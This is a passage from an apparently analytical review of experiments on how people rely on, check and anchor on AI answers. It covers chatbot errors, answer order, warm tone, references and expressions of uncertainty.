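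Offering money made people somewhat more careful. Among those who saw the AI's answers, it doubled the share of right answers and raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 1% to 7%. It did not improve the accuracy of people without AI. In the two earlier experiments that offered money, people could choose whether to ask the AI, and those with money at stake asked less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in one, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the other). Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on suspending judgement, but none of the three experiments supported this.

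Even so, people with money at stake answered far too often. Under the payment rule, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Of the answers people gave, about 45% were right without AI and 15% with it. On these figures, people lost about 4 cents each over the six questions without AI and about 39 cents with it. They would have lost nothing by saying "I don't know" every time.

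### What nearly constant errors can measure

The AI was almost always wrong because the researchers chose the questions and the model for that purpose, so the experiments measure the effect of a wrong answer, not the average effect of using AI. In July 2026, they put the same questions to three stronger models. By the researchers' own marking list, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse, and all three got the question about Monica's car wrong. If people had copied GPT-5.5's answers as readily as they copied the weaker model's, they would have got about 80% right, compared with the 27% people got without AI.

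Someone who copies every AI answer is right exactly as often as the AI. In the table, people with no AI and no money at stake were right on 27% of questions, so copying would give more right answers with any AI that is more than 27% accurate. But those people were wrong on only 38% of questions, because they often said "I don't know". Copying would therefore add wrong answers unless the AI were right at least 62% of the time. With an AI that is between 27% and 62% accurate, a copier would give more right answers and also more wrong ones.

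Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that. As Collins pointed out about the student predictions, whether it makes sense to follow advice depends on what people have reason to believe about it. Someone whose usual chatbot would get five of these six questions right has good reason to give its answer, and even to be 76% confident in it.

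The effect of money suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. People with money at stake got twice as many questions right as people without, even though the AI's advice was equally bad for both groups. Some of the people without money at stake must have known the answer, or been able to work it out, and followed the AI anyway.

### "Cognitive surrender"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles. The AI in the experiments was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the gains from its right answers can be compared with the losses from its wrong ones. The puzzles were adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many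 people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Some participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give either a right or a wrong answer. They consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even when it misled them.

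By these figures, access to the chatbot would improve average accuracy if the chatbot were right more than 15 / (25 + 15) = 38% of the time. Wrong answers lowered accuracy, but right ones raised it more, partly because people do badly on such puzzles by themselves.

Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from handing over a limited task, such as arithmetic to a calculator, while still judging the result. Their second experiment put people under time pressure, and their third paid for right answers and gave feedback after each puzzle. Both changes affected how well people did without AI, but wrong chatbot answers still lowered accuracy. People who followed the chatbot most tended to trust AI more, enjoy effortful thinking less and score lower on a reasoning test.

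A change in accuracy doesn't show what people were thinking, and sensible trust in a usually reliable chatbot would produce the same pattern. Still, these puzzles are better evidence of missing scrutiny than the film questions. People can't work out the colour of a cartoon turtle, but they could have caught a wrong puzzle answer without looking anything up, for example by adding $1.10 to 10 cents and seeing that the total is too high.

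### Whether people learn that an AI is unreliable

Neither the film questions nor most of the puzzles came with feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much feedback matters. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each and answered again. Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer may itself affect how much people rely on it. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, and for some participants it kept arguing for the wrong one.

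When people learned the right answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people showed no sign of noticing when theirs was always wrong.

These questions were hard to judge unaided, and students in a pilot got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. An assistant told to win an argument may also be more persuasive than a chatbot that has simply made a mistake. But the experiments suggest that people rely heavily on an AI from the start and rely on it less after seeing it fail, rather than coming to trust it as it proves right.

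People who notice an AI's mistakes don't always trust it less. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. About two-thirds of those who used language models said they had come across invented answers. Asked how such errors had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Of those who had met invented answers, 58% said they recognised them by their poor quality. They may well have missed more convincing ones, so chatbots probably seem more accurate to users than they are.

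### Who checks

Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone looked up the film details, and Jones and colleagues told people not to consult outside sources. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let people check however they liked and recorded which pages they opened.

In this experiment, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, with links to sources. For every participant, three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. People could click a button to see Google's ordinary results, and could also visit any other website or chatbot. A browser extension logged the addresses of the pages they visited.

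The researchers chose questions that a chatbot can get wrong. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, which hunted in Nepal and northern India, but the wrong version of the chatbot's answer was the malaria mosquito.

Most of the 199 people checked either every answer or none. On each of the six questions, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page, while 63 never opened any and 54 were in between. People were about as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one. Those who trusted chatbots in general were much less likely to look elsewhere, and one wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it." People also opened web pages more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, and nothing else had a clear effect.

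In a written comment at the end, 115 people said they checked only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong, but about half that many opened web pages on some questions and not others. Some of the 115 may have varied their checking in another way, such as by asking the chatbot a further question on some topics.

Fewer people probably check everything in ordinary life than in the study. Most of those invited left when they learned that they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusually diligent, or more diligent because someone was watching. The search button on every page may also have encouraged checking. Even so, those who checked preferred to search for themselves, and the chatbot's own links made up only about 1% of the ordinary pages people opened.

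People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones, and ended up slightly less accurate overall. This is the same general distrust as in the invented example at the start.

Participants who knew more about AI, measured by familiarity with terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt", did better when the chatbot was wrong and not clearly worse when it was right. They didn't check more often, but Yazan and colleagues suggest that they were better at judging what they found.

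### A warmer chatbot

Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's tone. Some participants saw a neutral version, while others saw the same content written warmly, with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis, and an offer to explore the topic further at the end.

When the chatbot was wrong, the warm tone roughly doubled the odds (the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of disagreeing) that people would choose its answer (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth makes people rely too much on wrong answers. But the odds rose almost as much when the chatbot was right, by a factor of about 1.9, though this just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). If the effect on right answers is real, a warm tone probably makes people agree more whether or not the answer is right.

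The warm tone did not measurably reduce accuracy, even on the questions where the chatbot was wrong. That is possible because each question had three wrong options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's answer could still choose another wrong one. Only seven people mentioned the tone in their comments. Four disliked it or found it misleading, and three said it helped or made them trust the chatbot.

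### Asking a second AI

Participants who opened more AI pages, such as other chatbots or Google's AI summaries, answered more questions correctly (p = 0.008). The number of ordinary web pages they opened made no detectable difference (p = 0.66). Yazan and colleagues therefore suggest that people could check an AI's answer with other AI tools.

This is only a correlation, because people chose whether to consult a second AI, and those who did may have been more motivated or better at this kind of question. Yazan and colleagues tested for this by comparing participants with each other and with their own usual behavior. Participants who used other AI tools more overall were more accurate than those who used them less (p < 0.001). But participants did no better on the questions where they used other AI tools more than they usually did (p = 0.98). If the second AI had been supplying right answers,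 accuracy should have risen on those questions.

A second AI may still be useful, since people may turn to one when a question is especially hard, which would hide some of the benefit. But the correlation was clear only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, people who consulted more AI pages were not reliably more accurate (p = 0.33). A second AI may have just confirmed good answers, and it can make the same mistake as the first on a question designed to trip chatbots up.

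The poor result for web search has similar problems, and the way the researchers made the questions put searchers at a further disadvantage. For each wrong chatbot answer, they used the most common misleading answer in the search results, so people who searched were likely to find the same mistake. One question asked which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia. The chatbot answered Venezuela, and Wikipedia's article on the subject also ranked Venezuela above Colombia.

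Many participants wrote that they looked for agreement between sources. This works well when the sources are independent, but in this experiment it could lead a careful person to the wrong answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that web search is a poor way to check ordinary AI errors, many of which don't appear in other sources.

### Hovering over references

Chatbots increasingly cite their sources, so the easiest way to check an answer is often to open one. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to use nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The students judged the accuracy of answers to questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn, without being told to look at the references.

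The rates at which students hovered over or clicked on references were below 25% for every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most systems, including some whose references the researchers rated as poor.

Those click rates are well above the rate of about 1% for links in Google's AI Overviews, as expected from students who were asked to judge accuracy. They also may not be as low as they look, because ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If 12% is the share of references clicked, students opened about one per answer, and one good source can be enough to check a short answer.

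Only 12 students took part, so the differences between systems mean little. Each student used all nine systems, so some may have grown tired of checking. The systems date from July 2025, and most have since changed. A hovering cursor is also a rough measure of attention, since a student may read a source's name without moving the mouse.

### Questioning the answer in real conversations

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), the largest study of everyday behaviour, analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from two public collections, one of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity chats that people had shared online, and one of ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to be recorded.

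A language model sorted the users' replies. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation, and the model labelled the reply as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it ("The notice says Monday"). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. A human reviewer agreed with about 90% of a sample of the "checking" and "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

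That is a lot of questioning compared with the car experiment, in which nobody caught the AI's error. The comparison is loose, though, because Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were right. The questioning will have included objections to correct answers as well as caught mistakes.

The questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. Biswas and Lin looked at 18,847 conversations with at least five replies of this kind. In the most sceptical tenth, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. About 14% of technical-help conversations were in that group, compared with 5% of writing conversations. This may be because a faulty computer command fails as soon as someone tries it, which gives users a kind of feedback that people in the other experiments lacked.

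Users who had just challenged an answer challenged the next one 35% of the time, compared with 10% for users who had just accepted one. One challenge might lead to another, or some conversations might contain more challenges overall. Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation to separate these explanations. About three-quarters of the gap remained, so most of it comes from differences between conversations. This fits the split between habitual checkers and non-checkers in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, but a conversation can also contain many challenges because the chatbot keeps getting things wrong.

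The wording of the answer made less difference. Users were only slightly more likely to check an answer if it expressed uncertainty. Many answers also gave users little to check. The software found references to research, experts or other authorities in 32% of them, though a small audit suggests that about a third of these detections were wrong. Only 1.3% contained a written web address. Users may have seen more links, because the saved conversations don't include every source shown on screen.

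Conversation logs can both overstate and understate how much people check. A user who asks "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though they have only asked the system that gave the answer. A user who opened a cited page, searched the web or asked a colleague before carrying on counts as accepting the answer. The logs also can't show what people believed or did afterwards.

The study also had to leave out any answer the user never replied to. Its figures therefore exclude anyone who asked a single question, read a wrong answer and closed the window, whether they believed the answer or checked it elsewhere.

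## Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

Starting from an AI answer matters only if people judge differently when they see it first than when they see it later. Most of the experiments so far compared people who saw an AI's answer with people who never did, so the answer may have persuaded people regardless of when they saw it. To test the effect of order, researchers have to give everyone the same information and vary when they see the AI's answer. They can show it later, or also have people record their own answer before seeing it. Much software, as Marcoccia and colleagues point out, may show AI suggestions before people have formed a view.

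### Pathologists and a weight of one half

The pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* measured how far experts shift their estimates towards an AI's. Its 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable on samples with too few tumour cells. Two weeks later, the participants estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

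The AI was a working system, so its errors were real. It was very accurate on about half the images and often far off on the rest. With its help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

The researchers report an average weight of advice of 0.51, but they used a variant of the usual formula. They divided the distance between the expert's first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the AI's figure. Because all distances count as positive, even a move away from the AI's figure adds to the score. For example, if an expert first says 30%, then says 20% after seeing an AI figure of 60%, the usual formula gives −0.33, while the variant gives 10 / (10 + 40) = 0.20.

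The researchers also used a regression to predict the second estimate from the first one and the AI's figure, which gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's figure. This method can also overstate the AI's influence, because an expert who ignores the AI will still tend to agree with it when both are close to the truth. If the AI and the experts were equally accurate, and the experts' errors in the two rounds were unrelated, the regression would give the AI a weight near 0.5 even if no expert had looked at its figure. Experts probably repeat some of their errors, which would lower that weight. To measure how much lower it would be, the researchers would have needed a group that made the second estimate without AI.

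Even if the true weight experts gave to the AI's figure were one half, that would be about right here, because the AI and the experts were similarly accurate. Excluding ties, the AI was closer to the right figure than the expert's first estimate in 297 of 531 cases (56%). The experts would still be biased if they gave the same weight to figures they could see were poor.

The experts may have been able to tell good advice from bad. In the regression, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. But some of this gap would appear even if the experts ignored the AI, since looking at an image again can also bring an estimate closer to the truth.

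Under the countdown, the regression weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The variant measure also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). The researchers interpret this as stronger anchoring under time pressure. But the countdown also made the experts' unaided estimates less accurate, while the AI's accuracy stayed the same, so relying more on the AI made sense.

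The researchers also checked whether experts put each sample on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of that line. These switches corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. Some experts might have switched on a second look even without the AI.

The study can't show whether order matters, because everyone in the second round had the AI's figure from the start.

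### Reading the X-ray first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, did vary the order. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, read 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings each X-ray showed. Eleven of them saw the AI's opinion together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional reading first, then saw the AI's opinion and could change their answers. A red triangle marked each finding that the AI rated at 60% or higher.

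| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist marked | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| X-rays on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

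*Only for findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree most.

The differences in agreement are small, and the tests were lenient (one-sided, with p = 0.04 for the first row and 0.07 for the second). Findings close to the 60% cut-off provide better evidence. The AI's confidence barely differs between a finding it rates at 59% and one it rates at 61%, but only the second gets a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's opinion at once marked 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, a 28-point jump. In the other group, which had given nearly all its answers before seeing any triangles, the figures were 25% and 40%. That 15-point jump can serve as a baseline. By this estimate, seeing a triangle from the start made radiologists about 13 points more likely to mark a finding.

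This barely changed overall accuracy, which was 91% for those who saw the AI's answer at once and 90% for the others. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because about 93% of the findings were absent, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored about 93%. The table's figures for the clearer findings are more useful. Radiologists who saw the AI's answer first scored 2 points higher when it was right and 4 points lower when it was wrong, so that order would be better if the AI were right more than about 67% of the time. This AI was right 94% of the time across all findings. But with only 19 people, both differences could easily be due to chance.

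A larger trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether the order mattered, using a customised version of GPT and 70 clinicians working on diagnostic cases. The AI gave its opinion either before or after the clinician's own assessment. In both versions, it then compared the two opinions and pointed out where they disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, but the difference was not significant. Those using their usual resources averaged 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%. The comparison of opinions may have made the order less important than it would be with an ordinary chatbot.

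Experiments with non-experts have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues describe two of them. In one, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who made a prediction before seeing the AI's did marginally better. In the other, an earlier experiment of their own, Fogliato and colleagues found no difference. In a third experiment, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people who answered first relied less on wrong advice.

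Committing to an answer first doesn't always protect people from wrong advice. Everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiment and in the first featured-snippet experiment answered before getting any advice, yet wrong advice often changed their minds. These participants knew little about the questions, whereas the radiologists were doing their usual job and had good reason to trust their own reading.

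### Changing only the order

Making people answer first changes the order and also gives them a position to defend. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, changed only the order, though with plain numbers instead of AI advice. They asked 289 people eight numerical questions, such as how long the Mississippi is. Everyone read background information and saw a number that was clearly too high or too low, some before the background and others after it.

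Wu and colleagues scored each estimate by dividing its distance from the number by the truth's distance from the number. A score of 0 means the person repeated the number, so lower scores mean stronger anchoring. People who saw the number first averaged 0.51, and those who saw it after the background averaged 0.68. In a second experiment with 175 people, the order mattered more when participants had to remember six digits during the task than when they had to remember two.

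This is what anchoring predicts, but the paper has problems. Wu and colleagues report a first effect of 0.52 standard deviations, within the 0.35 to 0.55 range their theory predicts. The averages and spreads they report imply an effect of about 0.8, well above that range. They also share the plans they registered before the experiments only on request. Until someone repeats the work, it is weak evidence that order matters.

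Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether the order in which people read AI summaries and customer reviews affects their judgments. They asked 278 people to rate four products sold on Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash, on five-point scales. People rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers edited Amazon's own AI summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each, and paired these with positive or negative reviews.

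The summary changed people's attitude to the product by about 0.89 points when they read it before the reviews, but only 0.39 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same effect in either order. Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchor on whichever source they see first.

Those figures measure only the change immediately after each source, and reviews read second could undo the summary's effect. The paper's regressions allow a rough estimate of people's final ratings when the two sources disagreed. Ratings ended up about 0.8 points from where they started, in the reviews' direction, if people read the summary first, and about 0.6 points in that direction if they read the reviews first. The source read last therefore seems to have had slightly more influence, which is the opposite of anchoring, but a difference this small may be chance.

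The summary's early influence would last if people stopped reading there, as many do with AI Overviews. People in the experiment also seem to have underestimated that influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it shifted their views more than the reviews did in about 28%.

### When an AI answers after the anchor

The Behavioural Insights Team tested whether an AI's help could undo an anchor that people had already seen (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). In the trial, 3,793 adults in the UK and the US answered questions designed to bring out well-known biases. One question asked whether more or fewer than 100 babies, or 50,000 for half the participants, are born in the United States each day. Everyone read that the number was random, then gave their own estimate. The right answer is about 9,900.

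One group of participants had no AI, and a second could click to ask a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third group had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. A fourth had to do the same, but their chatbot had instructions to help them reflect without giving the answer.

| | Gap between median estimates after the high and low numbers | Finished the survey |
|---|---|---|
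| No AI | about 24,000 | 94% |
| Optional AI | about 9,600 | 83% |
| Compulsory AI | about 2,000 | 70% |
| Compulsory AI that only prompted reflection | about 19,600 | 65% |

The anchor had almost no effect when people had to consult the ordinary chatbot, probably because it told them the answer. BIT's regression implies that their median estimate was close to the truth, at roughly 9,000 to 10,000, whichever number they had seen. The chatbot that encouraged reflection made no significant difference. A first number that people know to be random evidently has little influence once a credible source gives them a better one. The trial didn't include an AI that gave a wrong number of births, so it can't show whether people would have resisted a wrong answer.

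On other questions, the AI's effect depended on its advice. People who had to consult it were less swayed by money they had already spent on a hotel meeting room when a better one became free. But consulting the AI made them more susceptible to a "decoy", a poor magazine offer that makes a similar one look like a bargain. In BIT's own tests, the AI could recognise the trick and then recommend the offer the decoy was meant to promote. When participants later faced similar choices without AI, those who had used it did no better than the others.

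The dropout rates weaken all these comparisons. People who finished differed from those who left, and many more left when they had to use the AI. BIT tested its results by assuming that the missing people held the views least favorable to its findings, and found that some of the anchoring results could shrink substantially or reverse.

### When disagreeing takes more effort

People who see the AI's answer first can often agree with a single click, while disagreeing takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of extra work in *Bias in the Loop*. Their 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, including deliberate errors. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, and the other half also had to type in the right one.

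When people had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one of the AI's, they rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. They were still slightly more accurate overall (68%, compared with 66%) because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but this difference in accuracy disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have discouraged people from rejecting the AI's figures, whether right or wrong, much as general distrust makes people more likely to reject both.

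Beck and colleagues also offered half the participants a chance at a £0.75 bonus, which went to the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no clear effect on any measure. It may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or people may already have been doing their best. A bonus also can't easily make up for not understanding a rule, and participants caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, compared with 82% of misspelled or invented numbers.

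The AI's first three figures were all wrong for some participants and all right for others. This made no meaningful difference to how participants judged the next seven. However, they received no feedback, so those who missed the early errors had no reason to become suspicious.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People who were sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more of its errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers had survey answers from only 1,230 participants, and sceptical people may differ from enthusiasts in other ways. Scepticism was also unusually helpful here because four of the seven figures that counted towards accuracy were wrong.

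Everyone in this experiment saw the AI's figure while making a judgement, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better by reading the table first. But agreeing with the AI saves less work for someone who has already found the right figure.

### What answering first costs

The radiologists who recorded a provisional reading took no longer on average than the others. But the fastest radiologist averaged just over a minute per X-ray and the slowest more than six, so a real difference could have gone undetected in such a small group. Fogliato and colleagues cite other experiments in which people took longer when they had to wait for the AI's advice or ask for it.

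Answering first may take much more time when someone is researching an unfamiliar question. In the first car experiment, people took about half as long with an AI tool as with a search engine. If they had to search for their own answer before seeing the AI's, they would lose all of that saving. A quick guess would take almost no time, but it would give someone who knows little about cars no good reason to doubt the AI.

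People may also dislike the extra step. The radiologists who answered first rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, while those who saw its opinion at once rated it 4.2, even though both groups took about the same time. In BIT's trial, about a third of participants who were required to message the AI before answering left before the end. That requirement was different and involved waiting for the AI's reply, but the dropout is some evidence that people often leave an awkward interface when they can.

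The clearest drawback was that the radiologists hardly ever changed their minds. They revised only 70 of 10,560 provisional answers, including about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. The accuracy and agreement figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements, judged by the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists. The radiologists had some reason to be wary, since only 52% of the AI's red triangles were correct by the same standard.

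This may be because they were attached to their first answer, or because reopening a finished reading takes effort. Many of them spent little time looking at the AI's opinion. Fogliato and colleagues also cite research in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterwards, even when the change improved the result.

Fogliato and colleagues propose a compromise, which they did not test. Radiologists would see the AI's opinion immediately, but would have to write down their reasons for disagreeing with it on a critical finding if the AI was very confident. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that this requirement would make radiologists overrule the AI less often, including when it was wrong.

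## AI answers that state their uncertainty

Making people answer before they see the AI's answer, or justify every disagreement with it, affects how they treat both right and wrong AI answers. An AI system can be more selective by marking the answers that deserve doubt with an uncertainty expression (words, numbers or highlighting that show how likely an answer is to be right).

A warning is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones and leads people to check the answers that carry it. Suppose someone reads 100 AI answers, 10 of them wrong, and normally checks 20 of the 100 at random.

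| Invented case | Right answers checked (of 90) | Wrong answers checked (of 10) | Total checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| The same warning on every answer, which doubles checking | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Warnings on 8 wrong answers and 12 right ones, and the reader checks only those | 12 | 8 | 20 |

A warning on every answer doubles the amount of checking readers do and catches at most two more errors. When only some answers carry warnings, readers do the same amount of checking as without warnings but check four times as many wrong answers. A study that reports only how much people check therefore can't show whether they are checking the answers that are wrong.

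Most chatbots carry a general warning. In January 2026, ChatGPT displayed a warning that it can make mistakes and that users should consider checking important information. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a disclaimer of this kind on 508 people in Germany in October 2023. The participants read a chatbot's explanation of nanoparticles in sunscreen, but some first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality.

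The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its text. Participants who saw it rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. More than half the participants failed a question about whether they had received information on the data sources, but excluding them did not meaningfully change the results.

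The experiment can't show whether a disclaimer helps people catch errors, because the chatbot's text contained no errors and the researchers measured participants' opinions, not whether they checked the text. But a disclaimer that appears with every answer can't identify which answers are wrong.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, added statements of doubt to particular AI answers. They asked 404 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory. Participants could use any source and received $5 regardless of how well they did.

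Three groups also saw answers, with links, from what the researchers called "AI system A". Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had given these answers in July 2023, and the researchers chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw the answers without any expression of doubt. For the other two, half the answers began with doubt, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems like...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). A fourth group had no AI.

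| | Plain answers | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Said they used their own web search | 19% | 27% | 23% | 93% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

First-person doubt ("I'm not sure") significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear") had smaller, non-significant effects in the same direction. The two wordings didn't differ significantly from each other on these measures, so the evidence that first-person doubt works better is weak. One plausible reason it might is that people who saw the first-person wording more often attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations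 (21%, compared with 7%), while people who saw the impersonal wording more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question.

Kim and colleagues added expressions of doubt to answers at random, so a doubtful answer was no more likely to be wrong than a confident one. People in the first-person group still reported searching the web more often when an answer expressed doubt, for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others.

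Accuracy probably rose because half the AI's answers were wrong, so anything that made people less inclined to agree was likely to help. People in the first-person group were right on 76% of the questions where the AI expressed doubt, but also on 74% of those where it didn't, compared with 64% for plain answers. The occasional "I'm not sure" may have made them warier of everything the AI produced, although the groups may also have differed by chance.

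The results can be used to estimate when doubt is worth expressing. Within the first-person group, doubt lowered accuracy by 3.0 points (from 92.2% to 89.2%) when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points (from 43.6% to 52.0%) when the AI was wrong. On average, then, doubt helps if the answer has less than an 8.4 / (3.0 + 8.4) = 74% chance of being right. If the answer has a 95% chance of being right, doubt lowers accuracy by about 2.4 points. For the impersonal wording, which led people to reject more of the right answers, the threshold is about 57%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis with only four questions of each kind.

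People without AI were the most accurate group and the fastest. People who saw plain answers did about 11 points better than them when the AI was right (88.5% vs. 77.9%) and 32 points worse when it was wrong (33.0% vs. 64.7%). The AI would have to be right more than about 75% of the time for plain answers to improve accuracy on questions like these. Nearly everyone without AI searched the web, which evidently worked quite well for these questions.

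Companies may also lose users if their AI systems express doubt. People who saw answers with doubt expressed in the first person rated their willingness to use the system in future at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw plain answers.

### Marking words, arguments or the whole answer

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) used similar medical questions, again with four right AI answers and four wrong ones, but the uncertainty came from the model itself, GPT-4o mini. Nearly all of the 192 participants had a degree. They could open the answer's links or search Google inside the experiment, and the software recorded both.

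One group saw no information about uncertainty. A second saw red shading behind individual words, darker for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability. A third saw a diagram linking the answer's main claim to the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty percentage on each. The last saw a single bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with AI when it was right | Agreed with AI when it was wrong | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
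|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Single words | 89% | 57% | 65% | 4.16 |
| Relations between claims | 82% | 52% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% | 4.09 |

Shading individual words raised people's agreement with the AI by about six points, whether the AI was right or wrong. Perhaps a mostly unshaded answer looks as if someone has checked it and found only a few doubtful words. Shading can also mark words that give no reason for doubt, since a model may give a word a low probability just because several synonyms would have worked equally well. A warm tone may have had a similar effect on agreement in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

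Other experiments with highlighting have had different results. In the car experiment, coloured numbers helped people catch errors, but the researchers had chosen a mistake that the model made with low confidence. In Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral's experiment on AI search, highlighting lowered trust whether it showed high or low confidence.

The diagram of claims reduced checking. People who saw it opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34%. They were also more likely to say they had based their answer on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated studying the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere.

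However, people who saw the diagram still searched more often when the AI was wrong (33.9% of questions) than when it was right (15.7%). In the paper's breakdown, people who saw no uncertainty searched on about 33% and 27%, so the diagram seems to have mainly reduced unnecessary searches. If an AI were right on 90 of 100 questions, people with the diagram would search on about 14 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones, compared with about 24 and 3 for people without it.

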